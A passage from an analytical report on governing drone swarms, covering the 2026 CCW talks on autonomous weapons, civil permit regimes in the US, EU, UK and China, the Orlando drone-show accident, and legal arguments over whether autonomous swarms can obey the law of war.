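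AP reports that President Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and that Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. The two sides disagreed about the technology and about who should set the limits on its use. The Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit, while Anthropic wanted a reliability standard that it could enforce by contract.

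Such a contract can work a little like a licence, because it sets conditions and the supplier can withdraw its product if the customer breaks them. But a supplier seldom sees what happens on a classified network, and the customer can turn to a competitor with fewer conditions. The contract would also have limited effect on swarms, because the drones need only small onboard programs for recognition and task-sharing. A large language model is useful mainly for turning a commander's words into a plan, so a state that lost access to every restricted language model could still field the valley swarm.

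### What states agreed in Geneva

The CCW's expert group held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting that the report adopted on 4 September covers five subjects besides general principles: the characterisation of the weapons, prohibitions and regulations under the law of war, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. Delegations' statements at that meeting, recorded in the United Nations transcript, and the assessment by Human Rights Watch show how the result differs from the draft of December 2025:

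| Subject | December 2025 draft | Report of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that nobody can use lawfully | Use prohibited | Restrictions remain |
| Effects that users can't anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | No adequate prohibition, according to Brazil |
| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer of unlawful autonomous weapons | States "shall refrain", except for training and countermeasures | Removed |
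| A weapon changing its own mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Limits still missing, according to France |
| Human judgement and control | Needed, in a form that suits the context | Needed; people exercise it directly or indirectly, according to Italy |
| Ethical considerations | States to give them due regard | Removed |

Delegations could not agree on the wording of a paragraph on manufacture and transfer, even though the text was non-binding. On 3 September the Chair explained that some delegations would not accept the word "shall", because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. He removed the paragraph and suggested that it might return in later negotiations, according to the United Nations transcript of the session. Armenia regretted that the revised draft did not deal with transfers or with the risk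 that weapons would be diverted to other users. The report is therefore of little help to a government that wants to control the export of swarms.

For swarms, the most useful part of the December draft was a list of ways to control a weapon's effects. States were to limit the weapon's types of target, the duration and area of its operation, and the number of engagements it could undertake autonomously. They were also to keep it within a defined perimeter, restrict it to military objects and make sure it could be deactivated in time or would disable itself.

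Accounts of what became of this list differ in emphasis. In den Bosch said that the adopted text specifies how people exercise control and includes measures for doing so. Brazil called these measures a baseline, while Panama regretted the loss of guidance on applying human judgement and control in practice. The December list is therefore a better guide to what many states wanted than to what all of them accepted.

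### The valley swarm under the Geneva elements

Under the December list, a commander would have to set four limits before sending the 30 drones into the valley: armoured vehicles as the only targets, the valley as the area, a fixed duration and a maximum number of attacks. The maximum would apply to the whole swarm, since the characterisation treats it as one system. With a limit of 12, the 30 drones could make 12 attacks in total.

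The rule on mission parameters would allow some changes in flight. A drone could take over a target from one that had crashed, because it would still be doing the task the commander had set. But if the drones found nothing in the valley, they could not search the next valley on their own.

For deactivation, the draft let states provide a way for someone to switch the weapon off, a self-destruction or self-deactivation mechanism, or both. A jammed drone can't receive an order to stop, so a timer that disarms it after 40 minutes is a sensible safeguard. But the wording would also let a state rely on the timer alone. If an operator then realised after five minutes that the drones were attacking buses, nobody could stop them for another 35 minutes.

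Neither version requires a person to approve every strike. Italy's summary mentions indirect control, which suggests that limits set before launch could count as control. Türkiye went further, saying that control and human judgement should not mean constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. A state that wanted a person to review each of the swarm's attacks would have to require this in its own rules.

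Emergent behaviour receives little direct attention. In den Bosch said the risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances. For the valley swarm, this could mean testing it with lost drones and broken links and explaining the results to the commander. The final report no longer refers to predictability or reliability, so a state could test the swarm lightly and still claim it had done enough.

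The report creates no international licensing body. States would test, review and approve their own swarms, and no outside inspector could demand to see a target profile or attend a trial. Türkiye put on record its understanding that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data, which an outside examiner would need to check how a swarm selects targets. At the preparatory meeting, the United States suggested that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law of war to these weapons. India wanted a forum for comparing how governments put the agreed elements into practice. Such exchanges could spread good testing methods, but they could not stop a state from deploying a dangerous swarm.

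### Two more years of talks

By early September, 76 states supported negotiations on a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128. The month before, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, had counted 66 supporting parties. But the convention works by consensus, so a majority can't start negotiations if one party objects.

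Before the November review conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument. About 100 countries favoured binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. Russia's procedural objections led to several formal meetings being cancelled earlier in the week, diplomats said in The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

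After talking through the night, delegates reached a compromise that depended largely on the mandate's wording. Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group is to develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

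Austria had warned in September that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would solve nothing. It said the expert group's report fell well below its expectations and blamed a few delegations for proposing fundamental changes at the last minute. But it considered the report a solid enough basis for a protocol that separates acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones.

Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, because existing law already applies in full to weapons that use AI. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. Under this approach, a government could classify almost any swarm as controlled if someone had set it a task.

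Türkiye joined the consensus on the report but said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. It read even the paragraphs that use "must" as restating existing obligations, to the extent that those obligations apply to each state. Since Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, it said it would conduct legal reviews under its own obligations and not necessarily under Article 36.

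The United States seems willing to work out in detail how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but has not accepted that the result should be a new treaty. In 2025 it objected that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of the law of war, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. A year later it praised the group's explanation of control and human judgement, and asked for more meeting time and for subgroups on legal and technical questions.

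China committed to very little. In its statement, it welcomed the report, supported continuing to develop rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. It did not mention a binding treaty.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty with stricter rules than states have accepted. In its August working paper, the ICRC urged delegates to keep the draft's characterisation and prohibitions. Its proposed additional rules on targets would let the valley swarm attack armoured vehicles, but would make the swarm illegal if its target profiles included gun crews, because it would then target people directly. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons could also cover a swarm that attacked only tanks, if its makers couldn't foresee how the drones would behave together.

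After the conference, the ICRC called the result a missed opportunity and pointed to the UN General Assembly, where a single state can't block a resolution. In October, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to Anews. In its 2025 resolution, the Assembly had already affirmed that states must not use any weapon that can't comply with the law of war, and recognised that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances.

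General Assembly resolutions don't bind states, but supporters could use their majority there to start treaty talks outside the CCW. Russia called any move to another forum counterproductive. South Africa favours negotiations but also wanted to keep them in the CCW so that states with different security interests would take part. Singapore objected that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that have significant capabilities in these weapons. Switzerland prefers a binding instrument but is open to combining binding rules with political commitments, which might bring in some governments that would refuse to join if a treaty were the only option.

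## Permits for civil drone swarms

Civil aviation authorities already prohibit groups of drones by default. In the United States, one person may fly only one small drone at a time without approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The European Union, Britain and China also require approval for most flights in which one operator controls a swarm. Unlike the Pentagon, which approves its own drones, these authorities approve drones owned by others.

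### One person, one drone

Section 107.35 of the US federal aviation regulations, which covers drones under 55 pounds (25 kg), forbids anyone to steer, command or act as visual observer for more than one drone at a time. CustomsMobile's *Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* reproduces the text. A visual observer helps the pilot by watching the drone and the sky around it. The rule still applies when software flies the drones, according to FAA guidance quoted in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of Multiple Small Unmanned Aircraft*. But the section is on the eCFR's *List of regulations subject to waiver*, so the FAA may waive it for an operation it has approved.

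The rule limits the number of drones per person, whether or not the drones coordinate. One pilot needs a waiver to fly 500 scripted drones in a light show, even if the drones never exchange messages. Ten drones that divide tasks among themselves by radio need no waiver under this section if each has its own pilot. Two pilots flying one drone each need a waiver if they share a visual observer.

According to the FAA's *Part 107 Waiver Section Specific Evaluation Information*, an applicant has to describe the operation, list its hazards, and rate how severe and how likely each one is before and after safety measures. The applicant also has to provide evidence that each measure works. The FAA does not evaluate the drone or its software unless the model goes through type certification, which most small drones never do. Applicants therefore have to make the operation safe mainly by using a closed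 site without bystanders, flying drones too light to hurt anyone, or keeping far enough away from people.

One accepted method is a buffer zone at least as wide as the maximum altitude, so a group that flies at 400 feet stays at least 400 feet from anyone not involved. The FAA adds that fast or gliding drones may need more room. This ratio protects people less well when drones fly low and fast. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses power at 400 feet while moving sideways at 45 miles per hour falls for five seconds and lands about 330 feet away, within the buffer. From 100 feet at the same speed, it lands about 165 feet away, outside a 100-foot buffer.

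A buffer is very useful for swarms because it works even if nobody can predict how the drones will behave inside it. But it protects only people outside the boundary, and only if the operator has put the boundary in the right place.

Waivers have become broader over time. Early waivers for flying several drones at once covered a specific type of aircraft at a specific location, according to AviTrader's *AiRXOS receives nationwide approval for multiple unmanned aircraft operations* (2019). AiRXOS, owned by GE Aviation, then obtained a waiver that let operators fly any small drones at any suitable site in the country if they met an approved checklist. This is close to a general permit, since the FAA approves the checklist once instead of reviewing each flight.

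### Three spray drones and one pilot

Drones of 55 pounds or more are subject to older rules written for crewed aircraft with at least one pilot each. A company that can't comply has to ask for an exemption. In August 2023 the Texas manufacturer Hylio asked the FAA to let one pilot fly three AG-230 crop-spraying drones, weighing up to 165 pounds each, at night and without a visual observer. The agency agreed in early 2024.

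The FAA's *Grant of Exemption* (2024) bases the decision largely on where and how the drones fly. They spray from about ten feet above the crop, over closed rural land, and the pilot must keep them in sight. Software flies the drones, and the pilot takes manual control only if something goes wrong, such as a motor failing or a drone leaving its permitted area.

One laptop sends commands to all three drones over an encrypted radio link. Each drone also has its own backup hand controller, which shows video from that drone so the pilot doesn't pick up the wrong controller. At night, the lights on each drone match its colour on the laptop screen. If the pilot recalls all three, they return at 20, 30 and 40 feet to avoid hitting each other.

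The National Agricultural Aviation Association, which represents the crewed crop-spraying industry, objected that it could not assess safety measures that Hylio had kept confidential. It also questioned whether one pilot with three drones, possibly in the dark, could keep pesticides from endangering people or property. The FAA replied that pilots must pass tests on handling and applying chemicals. These tests are a good measure of what pilots know, but provide little evidence of whether a pilot can watch three drones at once.

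The FAA had allowed another company, DroneSeed, five drones per pilot, but it limited Hylio to three because of the night flights and the lack of an observer. In its published analysis, the FAA describes the lower limit as an extra precaution, not the result of a fan-out calculation. The exemption covers only Hylio and its staff, so a rival with identical drones would have to apply separately.

### The Orlando accident

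On 21 December 2024, a 500-drone show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, injured a seven-year-old boy so badly that he needed open-heart surgery. Sky Elements, the company running the show, had a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration. Each drone weighed about 2.2 pounds (1 kg), according to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

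The board's final report, published in September 2026, traces the accident to the settings on the ground. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), the centre of the show in the software was about five metres from its intended position, so the system assigned drones to the wrong flight paths. Several drones crossed paths during take-off and collided. The show's heading was also off by about seven degrees, and the misalignment moved the flight area about 18 metres closer to the spectators.

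The drone that hit the boy had been in the air for less than a minute. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that it climbed to about 138 feet, hovered and then descended after an impact. It reached 66 miles per hour before it crossed the geofence, the virtual boundary meant to contain it, and its last recorded speed was about 45 miles per hour. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements had reduced the geofence's buffer from five metres to one metre, but nobody had updated the pilot's laptop.

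The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to position the centre of the show correctly over the launch site. It also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to check critical settings. The pilot, who had worked on about 300 shows, told investigators that another five or ten minutes and one more run through the checklist might have prevented the accident.

These drones followed a script, so the accident is not evidence that emergent behaviour is dangerous. Drones that could sense their neighbours might have avoided the collisions. The accident does show how one mistake can spread when one person controls a large group. This error affected the whole show, while a pilot who enters a wrong position for a single drone endangers only that flight. Failures in a real swarm could also be linked, because its drones usually run the same software.

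The pilot also had poor options after the collisions. Pausing the show would have taken several steps and left the crew to recover hundreds of drones from the air, so the pilot judged it safest to let the remaining drones finish. They landed without further incident. A waiver that only required a stop button would have added little, since the pilot could intervene but thought it would make things worse.

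The FAA suspended Sky Elements' waiver after the accident, according to DroneDJ's *Misaligned drones, tech failures* (2025). The company says it now requires two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists, independent checks of the settings, larger safety zones and locked flight settings. An authority could require all of these for any light-show waiver. They would cost far less than examining the code, and the independent check addresses the error that started the accident.

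The approvals and reports contain little other evidence about accidents. When the FAA considered Hylio's request, it searched its data on commercial farm drones and found no mid-air collisions or near misses. This is reassuring about farm drones in general, but it is weaker evidence about drones flown in groups, because such flights usually required one pilot for each drone.

### From the pilot to the operator

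Under existing US rules, most commercial pilots need a waiver to fly a drone beyond their sight. On 7 August 2025 the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, that would make such flights routine. Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final version. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, a White House office received the rule on 10 July and was still reviewing it as the deadline approached.

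The published proposal is probably a good guide to the final rule. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said that what the public had seen was "very much what's coming". The details below could still change before the department publishes the rule.

The proposal would allow smaller or less risky operations under a permit, and larger ones under a certificate that brings closer FAA supervision. A permit holder could have up to 100 active drones for delivering packages, and up to 25 for farming, aerial surveying or work in the civic interest, such as helping the emergency services. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, flights would stay at or below 400 feet and start from designated sites with controlled access, and the FAA would have to approve the area.

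The fleet limits apply to an organisation. They don't determine how many drones one person may supervise, so a company with 25 drones could employ ten supervisors or try to manage with one. The limits also count drones the same way whether or not they are coordinated, so 25 drones inspecting 25 separate pipelines would use up the same allowance as a swarm of 25 over one field.

The larger change is that Part 108 would place responsibility on organisations, whereas existing rules are built around individual pilots, according to AirData's *Part 108*. The organisation would appoint an operations supervisor, who answers for the whole operation, and flight coordinators, who follow the flights and can intervene. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. Manufacturers would have to declare that their aircraft meet standards accepted by the FAA, which would partly make up for waivers being granted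 without a software review.

Licensing the company suits swarms better than a rule about pilots, because one person can hardly be said to fly 25 drones that divide the work among themselves. It would also have suited the Orlando case, where the missing second check was a fault in how the company worked. An authority that licenses the company can require such a check before takeoff. The risk is that nobody on duty feels responsible for a particular drone. A permit could reduce this risk by requiring the company to name a flight coordinator for each group and to record who was on duty.

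### Europe, Britain and China

EU Implementing Regulation 2019/947 sorts drone flights by risk. Flights in the "open" category need no prior approval, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kg, stay below 120 metres and, with narrow exceptions, remain within the pilot's sight. Riskier flights fall into the "specific" category and normally need authorisation from a national authority. The most dangerous flights, such as those carrying passengers, fall into the "certified" category and follow rules similar to those for airliners.

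The EU regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, so a swarm that plans its own search is not autonomous if the pilot can recall it. The FAA similarly corrected Hylio in a footnote for calling its spray drone "fully autonomous", because the drone requires human involvement. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, by contrast, a weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous even if an operator can stop it. A law on armed swarms that used the civil definition would exempt nearly all of them.

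For the specific category, operators usually use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). They score the risk to people on the ground based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and the risk of meeting other aircraft based on the type of airspace. The two scores together give a level from I to VI, and operators have to provide stronger evidence at higher levels.

Some operators can avoid individual authorisation by declaring that a flight follows one of two standard scenarios, but these allow each pilot only one drone at a time, so they cannot be used for a swarm. An organisation with a strong safety record can also obtain a certificate that lets it authorise some of its own operations. Britain kept the EU regulation in its own law after Brexit, and in 2025 it introduced a British version of SORA.

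Under China's Interim Regulations on the Administration of Unmanned Aircraft Flight, in force since January 2024, small drones generally don't need approval for each flight in low-altitude airspace that the authorities have opened to them, and neither do ordinary farm drones at work. But both need approval to fly as a cluster. The regulations define a cluster as several drones that one system controls at the same time for the same task, with linked control data and in relatively close formation.

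| System | When a group of drones needs approval | What the authority mainly examines |
|---|---|---|
| US, small drones | One person flies or observes more than one | Hazards, site and distance from people |
| US, proposed Part 108 | Any flight under the new rules | The organisation, its fleet and the flight area |
| EU and Britain | The flight falls outside the open category | Risk on the ground and in the air, and the operator's evidence |
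| China | The drones fly as a cluster, or the flight needs approval anyway | The planned flight and the airspace |

Of these rules, only the Chinese one requires approval because drones are coordinated, and its definition is still open to dispute. An operator could claim that ten drones spread over several square kilometres are not in close formation, even though they share a task and a control system.

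### Ten drones over a forest

Suppose a volunteer rescue charity wants to search for missing hikers in a forest of 16 square kilometres. It has ten drones, each less than a metre across, which divide up the forest by bidding. One person supervises the drones but cannot see most of them through the trees. The charity is acting on its own initiative, so its search is not covered by the exemption from EU aviation law for searches carried out by or for a public authority.

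In the United States, the charity needs waivers of the rules that limit each person to flying one drone at a time and require them to keep it in sight. Rupprecht Law's *Sample 107.35 Waiver Application* reproduces the FAA's model application for four drones. The charity could start from that, but its safety case has to address the hazards of its own flights.

The drones need to return at different heights so that they don't collide. With Hylio's spacing of ten feet and trees up to 100 feet tall, the lowest might return at 130 feet and the highest at 220. A buffer equal to the altitude would then be 220 feet wide. This is easy to arrange at the edge of the forest, but inside it the buffer conflicts with the purpose of the flight, because a missing hiker is a bystander whom a drone has to find. The charity could use drones too light to injure anyone, or program a drone that detects a person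 to stay back and film from the side.

The charity must also keep its drones clear of other aircraft. In its guidance, which is several years old, the FAA said it had not yet approved any detection technology as sufficient under a waiver, except in test cases and to gather information. The charity could post observers instead. According to the FAA, a person can generally spot an approaching aircraft 1.5 miles away. In its worked example, spotting the aircraft, deciding what to do and landing the drone take 30 seconds, during which an aircraft at 120 knots covers one nautical mile. The FAA subtracts this from 1.5 and concludes that a drone may be up to half a nautical mile, or 926 metres, from the observer.

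But the 1.5 miles are statute miles, which are shorter than nautical miles, so only about 560 metres remain once both distances are in the same unit. To cover 16 square kilometres, the charity would need at least six observers using the FAA's figure and at least 17 using the corrected one. Each observer would also need a clear view of the sky, which is hard to find in a forest.

The EU procedure starts with the SORA scores. Small drones flying out of sight over sparsely populated land typically have a ground risk class of 3. Low flight in uncontrolled rural airspace is normally in the second-lowest air risk class. Together these classes give level II out of VI, so the charity needs fairly modest evidence of its training, maintenance and emergency procedures. It also has to show how it would detect other aircraft and keep a faulty drone from flying into a neighbouring village.

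The SORA tables have no entry for the number of drones. If each drone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing in an hour and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one drone in a swarm of ten will crash in that hour is about 1 in 1,000. A shared software fault could bring down several at once. The national authority can ask about this, but the scoring process does not prompt it to.

Neither system automatically tests how the drones divide the forest among themselves. An authority could test this cheaply by requiring a trial in which the charity switches off two drones and cuts the radio link to a third. The other seven should take over the areas those three were covering, without leaving the forest or their assigned heights, and the disconnected drone should return home.

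Part 108 could help the charity, since ten drones are well below the proposed limit of 25. The charity might get approval for the whole forest before anyone goes missing. But under the proposal it would have to launch from a designated site, which may be far from where the hiker was last seen. China's regulations have a faster procedure for emergencies. Rescuers apply 30 minutes before take-off and should receive an answer at least ten minutes before it, whereas ordinary applicants must apply by noon the day before.

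### The case for looser rules

Supporters of looser rules argue that individual approvals are too slow and too narrow. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* says that keeping every drone in sight is a serious limitation in disasters, where the area that needs inspection can stretch for dozens of miles. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry association AUVSI, accepts that waivers and exemptions have made useful commercial projects possible but argues that this patchwork prevents those projects from growing.

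The FAA can speed up approvals for emergency responders, which weakens the argument from disasters a little. Approving teams in advance would answer it better. The charity's drones, training and procedures don't change from one search to the next, so an authority could examine them once and then clear only the airspace on the day of each search.

The case for permitting drone swarms in farming rests mainly on cost. Hylio says one drone can treat about 50 acres an hour, so three could treat 150 (Electronics360, *Startup receives FAA clearance to fly swarm drones with 1 pilot*, 2024). If a pilot costs $45 an hour, the labour cost falls from 90 cents an acre to 30. The company also says its drones cost about a quarter as much to buy as conventional machinery, and between a quarter and a third as much to run (St. Joseph Post, *FAA clears “Drone Swarms” for agriculture*, 2024). These figures come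 from a company that sells the drones, but the saving on pilots follows directly from letting one person supervise three machines.

Farm drones can also replace crewed spray planes, which are more dangerous. The FAA notes that such a plane can weigh thousands of pounds and carry hundreds of gallons of fuel and chemicals, and it judged that even three AG-230s are less hazardous. Refusing permission would not necessarily have made anyone safer, since the farmer might have hired a plane instead.

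Keller Cliffton, chief executive of the delivery company Zipline, said at the event covered by FedScoop that uncertainty about regulation is the fastest way to stop private investment in drones. This is a good reason to publish clear standards, but not necessarily lenient ones. Applicants can plan more easily around a strict buffer they know about than around a generous waiver they may never get.

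### The case for tighter rules

Collision with crewed aircraft is the most disputed risk. Part 108 as proposed would often give drones priority over aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) lists exceptions for busy controlled airspace, the most densely populated areas, and aircraft taking off or landing at an airport or heliport. More than half of the comments in the original consultation concerned these provisions, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. Many critics warned that changing priority from place to place would cause confusion.

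A swarm makes collisions harder to avoid, because the pilot of a low-flying helicopter may see one drone, turn away from it and meet another. A permit could require the entire group to descend or land as soon as any member detects an aircraft. This would interrupt some searches and deliveries needlessly, but the pilot would not have to spot every drone. AVweb also mentions a GAO report that found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones, which is a reason to start with small groups.

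Swarms also raise privacy concerns, which have less to do with flight safety. One drone can film a garden only until its battery runs low, but ten can take turns and film it all day, or follow ten people home from a demonstration. Aviation permits are poorly suited to preventing this, because the engineers who assess buffer zones have no particular expertise in surveillance. Limits on what operators may record, keep and share would address the harm more directly, and would also apply to single drones. Permit records of who flew where can still help people who have been filmed find out whom to complain to.

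Hacking is more clearly a reason for stricter permits. If one laptop commands the whole group, an intruder who takes it over may control every drone. Encryption protects the radio link but not a computer that someone has infected. Hylio's separate hand controllers are a sensible safeguard for three drones, but a pilot can't carry 25 controllers. Larger groups could instead have a second, independent channel that can only order the drones to land.

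Radio interference can cause damage even when nobody is attacking the swarm. For flights beyond visual line of sight, the FAA advises against relying on radio equipment without a protected frequency, because its users must accept interference from others. A swarm is especially vulnerable if its drones depend on the same channel to receive signals from the operator and from each other. The authority should therefore observe a trial with the link blocked, even if the drones are unarmed.

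Someone could also turn a civil swarm into a weapon. A crop-spraying drone has a tank, a pump and software for covering an area evenly, and Hylio's request included carrying and releasing hazardous cargo. The permit process offers some protection, because American drone pilots must pass security vetting to get a certificate. But an attacker can fly without applying, so checks on buyers and controls on the coordination software would give more protection than a stricter permit for farmers.

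## Whether an autonomous swarm can obey the law of war

Civil permits protect bystanders mainly by keeping drones away from them. An army might send an armed swarm to a place full of civilians, so the law of war has to protect them by controlling what the drones attack. If no autonomous swarm could comply with that law, licensing would be pointless, because such swarms would already be illegal. If some swarms can comply in some places, a licensing authority has to work out which ones and where.

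### Three duties in every attack

Additional Protocol I sets out three duties, which also bind states outside the protocol as customary law.

- **Distinction:** Attackers may target only combatants and military objectives. They may not attack civilians, or soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Indiscriminate attacks, such as those with a weapon that nobody can aim at a specific military objective, are also illegal.
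- **Proportionality:** Attackers may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precautions:** Attackers must do everything feasible to check the target and minimise civilian harm. They must also call off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

None of these duties forbids all civilian deaths. Wood (2026) points out in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that an army may attack a military target knowing that civilians will die, provided that it minimises the harm and the harm isn't excessive.

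### The Red Cross argument

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025 and reissued in 2026, contains the best-known legal argument against complex swarms. It has three premises:

1. Before activating an autonomous weapon, commanders must judge whether every strike it could make would be lawful.
2. Complex swarms may show emergent behaviour, which people can forecast only as probabilities.
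3. A commander therefore can't reasonably anticipate the effects well enough to direct the swarm or limit its effects as the law requires.

The ICRC concludes that such weapons, which it describes in this context as based on machine learning, would likely be indiscriminate by nature. That would make them illegal everywhere, however carefully an army used them.

### Judging every strike before launch

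Nobody intervenes after an autonomous weapon is launched, so any human judgement has to come before then. States disagree about whether the law requires that judgement. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a SIPRI report (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), describes two readings. Under the first, the law regulates only effects, so an army may use any mix of people and machines that produces lawful results. Under the second, people must also make certain evaluations themselves. The ICRC takes the second view and notes that Additional Protocol I addresses some duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

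Under either reading, a commander has to foresee a weapon's effects, so the disagreement matters less here than it seems. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that it would most likely be unlawful to use a weapon whose effects nobody can sufficiently foresee.

Taken literally, a duty to ensure that every possible strike is lawful would rule out almost any weapon, since some error is always possible. The ICRC softens the duty by asking commanders to account for reasonably foreseeable changes. It says they could do this by attacking only targets whose legal status is likely to stay the same between launch and strike, such as tanks.

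Whether a person may lawfully be attacked can change within seconds. The ICRC argues that software can't reliably recognise surrender, partly because there is no single agreed signal. Some states, including Belgium and France, treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including Canada and the United States, treat it as a request to talk. Wood replies that the law protects only soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, and that machines can recognise raised hands and discarded weapons. Machines may be able to do so when a soldier is standing in the open, but the claim is less convincing when a soldier is lying wounded in a trench.

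Swarms make this problem worse because one drone may attack a soldier whom another wounded moments earlier. The ICRC warns that using swarms against people could amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Wood accepts that an autonomous weapon guaranteed to kill every enemy soldier would be illegal, and suggests single strikes as one way to avoid this. A swarm could follow that advice by recording each person it has hit and forbidding a second strike, but the drones can't share that record if jamming cuts the links between them.

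### Forecasts made of probabilities

Artillery is also somewhat unpredictable. Shells fired from one gun at the same settings scatter around the aim point, and crews know the pattern from test firing. Wood argues that a weapon only has to be predictable enough for a particular mission, so a less predictable weapon has fewer lawful uses.

The comparison with artillery has limits. Suppose nearly all of a gun's shells land within 200 metres of the aim point, an area of about 0.13 square kilometres. A swarm searching a strip ten kilometres long and two wide can make a mistake anywhere in 20 square kilometres, an area about 160 times as large. A stray shell may also land in an empty field, whereas a drone that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier will probably hit the bus.

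A swarm's probabilities are also harder to estimate than a gun's. A gun scatters its shells much the same way on the range and in battle, but a swarm's behaviour depends on its surroundings, and the enemy controls some of those. The ICRC mentions deception, hacking and unforeseen interactions with the enemy's own weapons. Trials can't fully test for these, because they can't include decoys the enemy hasn't built yet. The ICRC's second premise is therefore true, but the more serious problem is that the estimated probabilities may be wrong.

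### When unpredictable means indiscriminate

A swarm's unpredictability can be legally harmless if its task is narrow. Suppose a navy sends 12 drones into a strait that contains six enemy warships and no other vessels. There are about 2.2 billion ways to distribute 12 drones among six ships, and the commander can't predict which of these will occur, but in every case the drones attack only warships. If a hospital ship enters the strait, some of the possible outcomes become unlawful, even though the swarm is no more complex.

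The ICRC's conclusion is therefore too broad to apply to all swarms. Its argument also shifts from swarms to machine learning, which overlap only partly. Drones that bid for targets under fixed rules can show emergent behaviour without learning, and a single munition can learn without being part of a swarm.

The conclusion is most convincing for a swarm that keeps learning during an attack, because the weapon that strikes is no longer quite the one the developers tested. The ICRC's rule is more suitable for other swarms. It considers an attack indiscriminate if the user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain the weapon's effects in the circumstances, and compares this to firing blind. Under that rule, the same swarm could be lawful in the strait and unlawful over a town. Wood similarly argues that the law forbids particular uses of autonomous weapons, not the whole class.

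### The arithmetic of error

A swarm that makes 200 engagements against armoured vehicles in and around a town, with a 1 per cent chance of misidentifying each target, will make two errors on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. For a mission with three engagements, it is only 3 per cent. Even with equally accurate software, a commander should expect to hit something by mistake in the larger mission but not in the smaller one.

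The ICRC and Wood draw different legal conclusions from an expected error. According to the ICRC, an attack is indiscriminate if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. At 87 per cent, the commander clearly could expect this if most of the mistakes would involve civilian vehicles. Wood would count the two errors as expected civilian harm and ask whether that harm was excessive and whether another weapon would cause less.

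Wood's main example is an enemy command centre with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill all of them. A small armed drone would probably shoot three to five of them, because its software sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. One objection is that the bomb's victims die because they are near a target, while the drone selects its victims individually. Wood replies that the officer directs both weapons at the command centre and that the drone has no intentions of its own. On this view the drone is lawful, and the duty to minimise harm may require the officer to use it.

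Wood's argument is good when a person has already identified the target, as with the building. When the swarm is searching over the town, however, only the recognition software connects each strike to a military objective. If the software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, nobody has directed that strike at anything military. The ICRC's rule is therefore better suited to a swarm that searches for targets.

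The 87 per cent figure also depends on the errors being independent, which is unlikely when all the drones run the same software. Suppose instead that the software makes no mistakes in 98 missions out of 100. In the other two, fresh snow has changed how vehicles look, and it misidentifies half of its targets. The average error rate is still 1 per cent, but the pattern is very different:

| | Independent errors | Errors caused by snow |
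|---|---|---|
| Expected wrongful strikes per mission | 2 | 2 |
| Missions with at least one wrongful strike | 87% | 2% |
| Wrongful strikes when a mission goes wrong | Usually one to four | About 100 |
| Chance that 20 trial missions show no errors | Almost zero | 67% |

A long run of missions without errors is weak evidence that a swarm is safe. Trials should vary the weather, camouflage and jamming, because another 20 missions in good weather would show little about how the swarm performs in snow.

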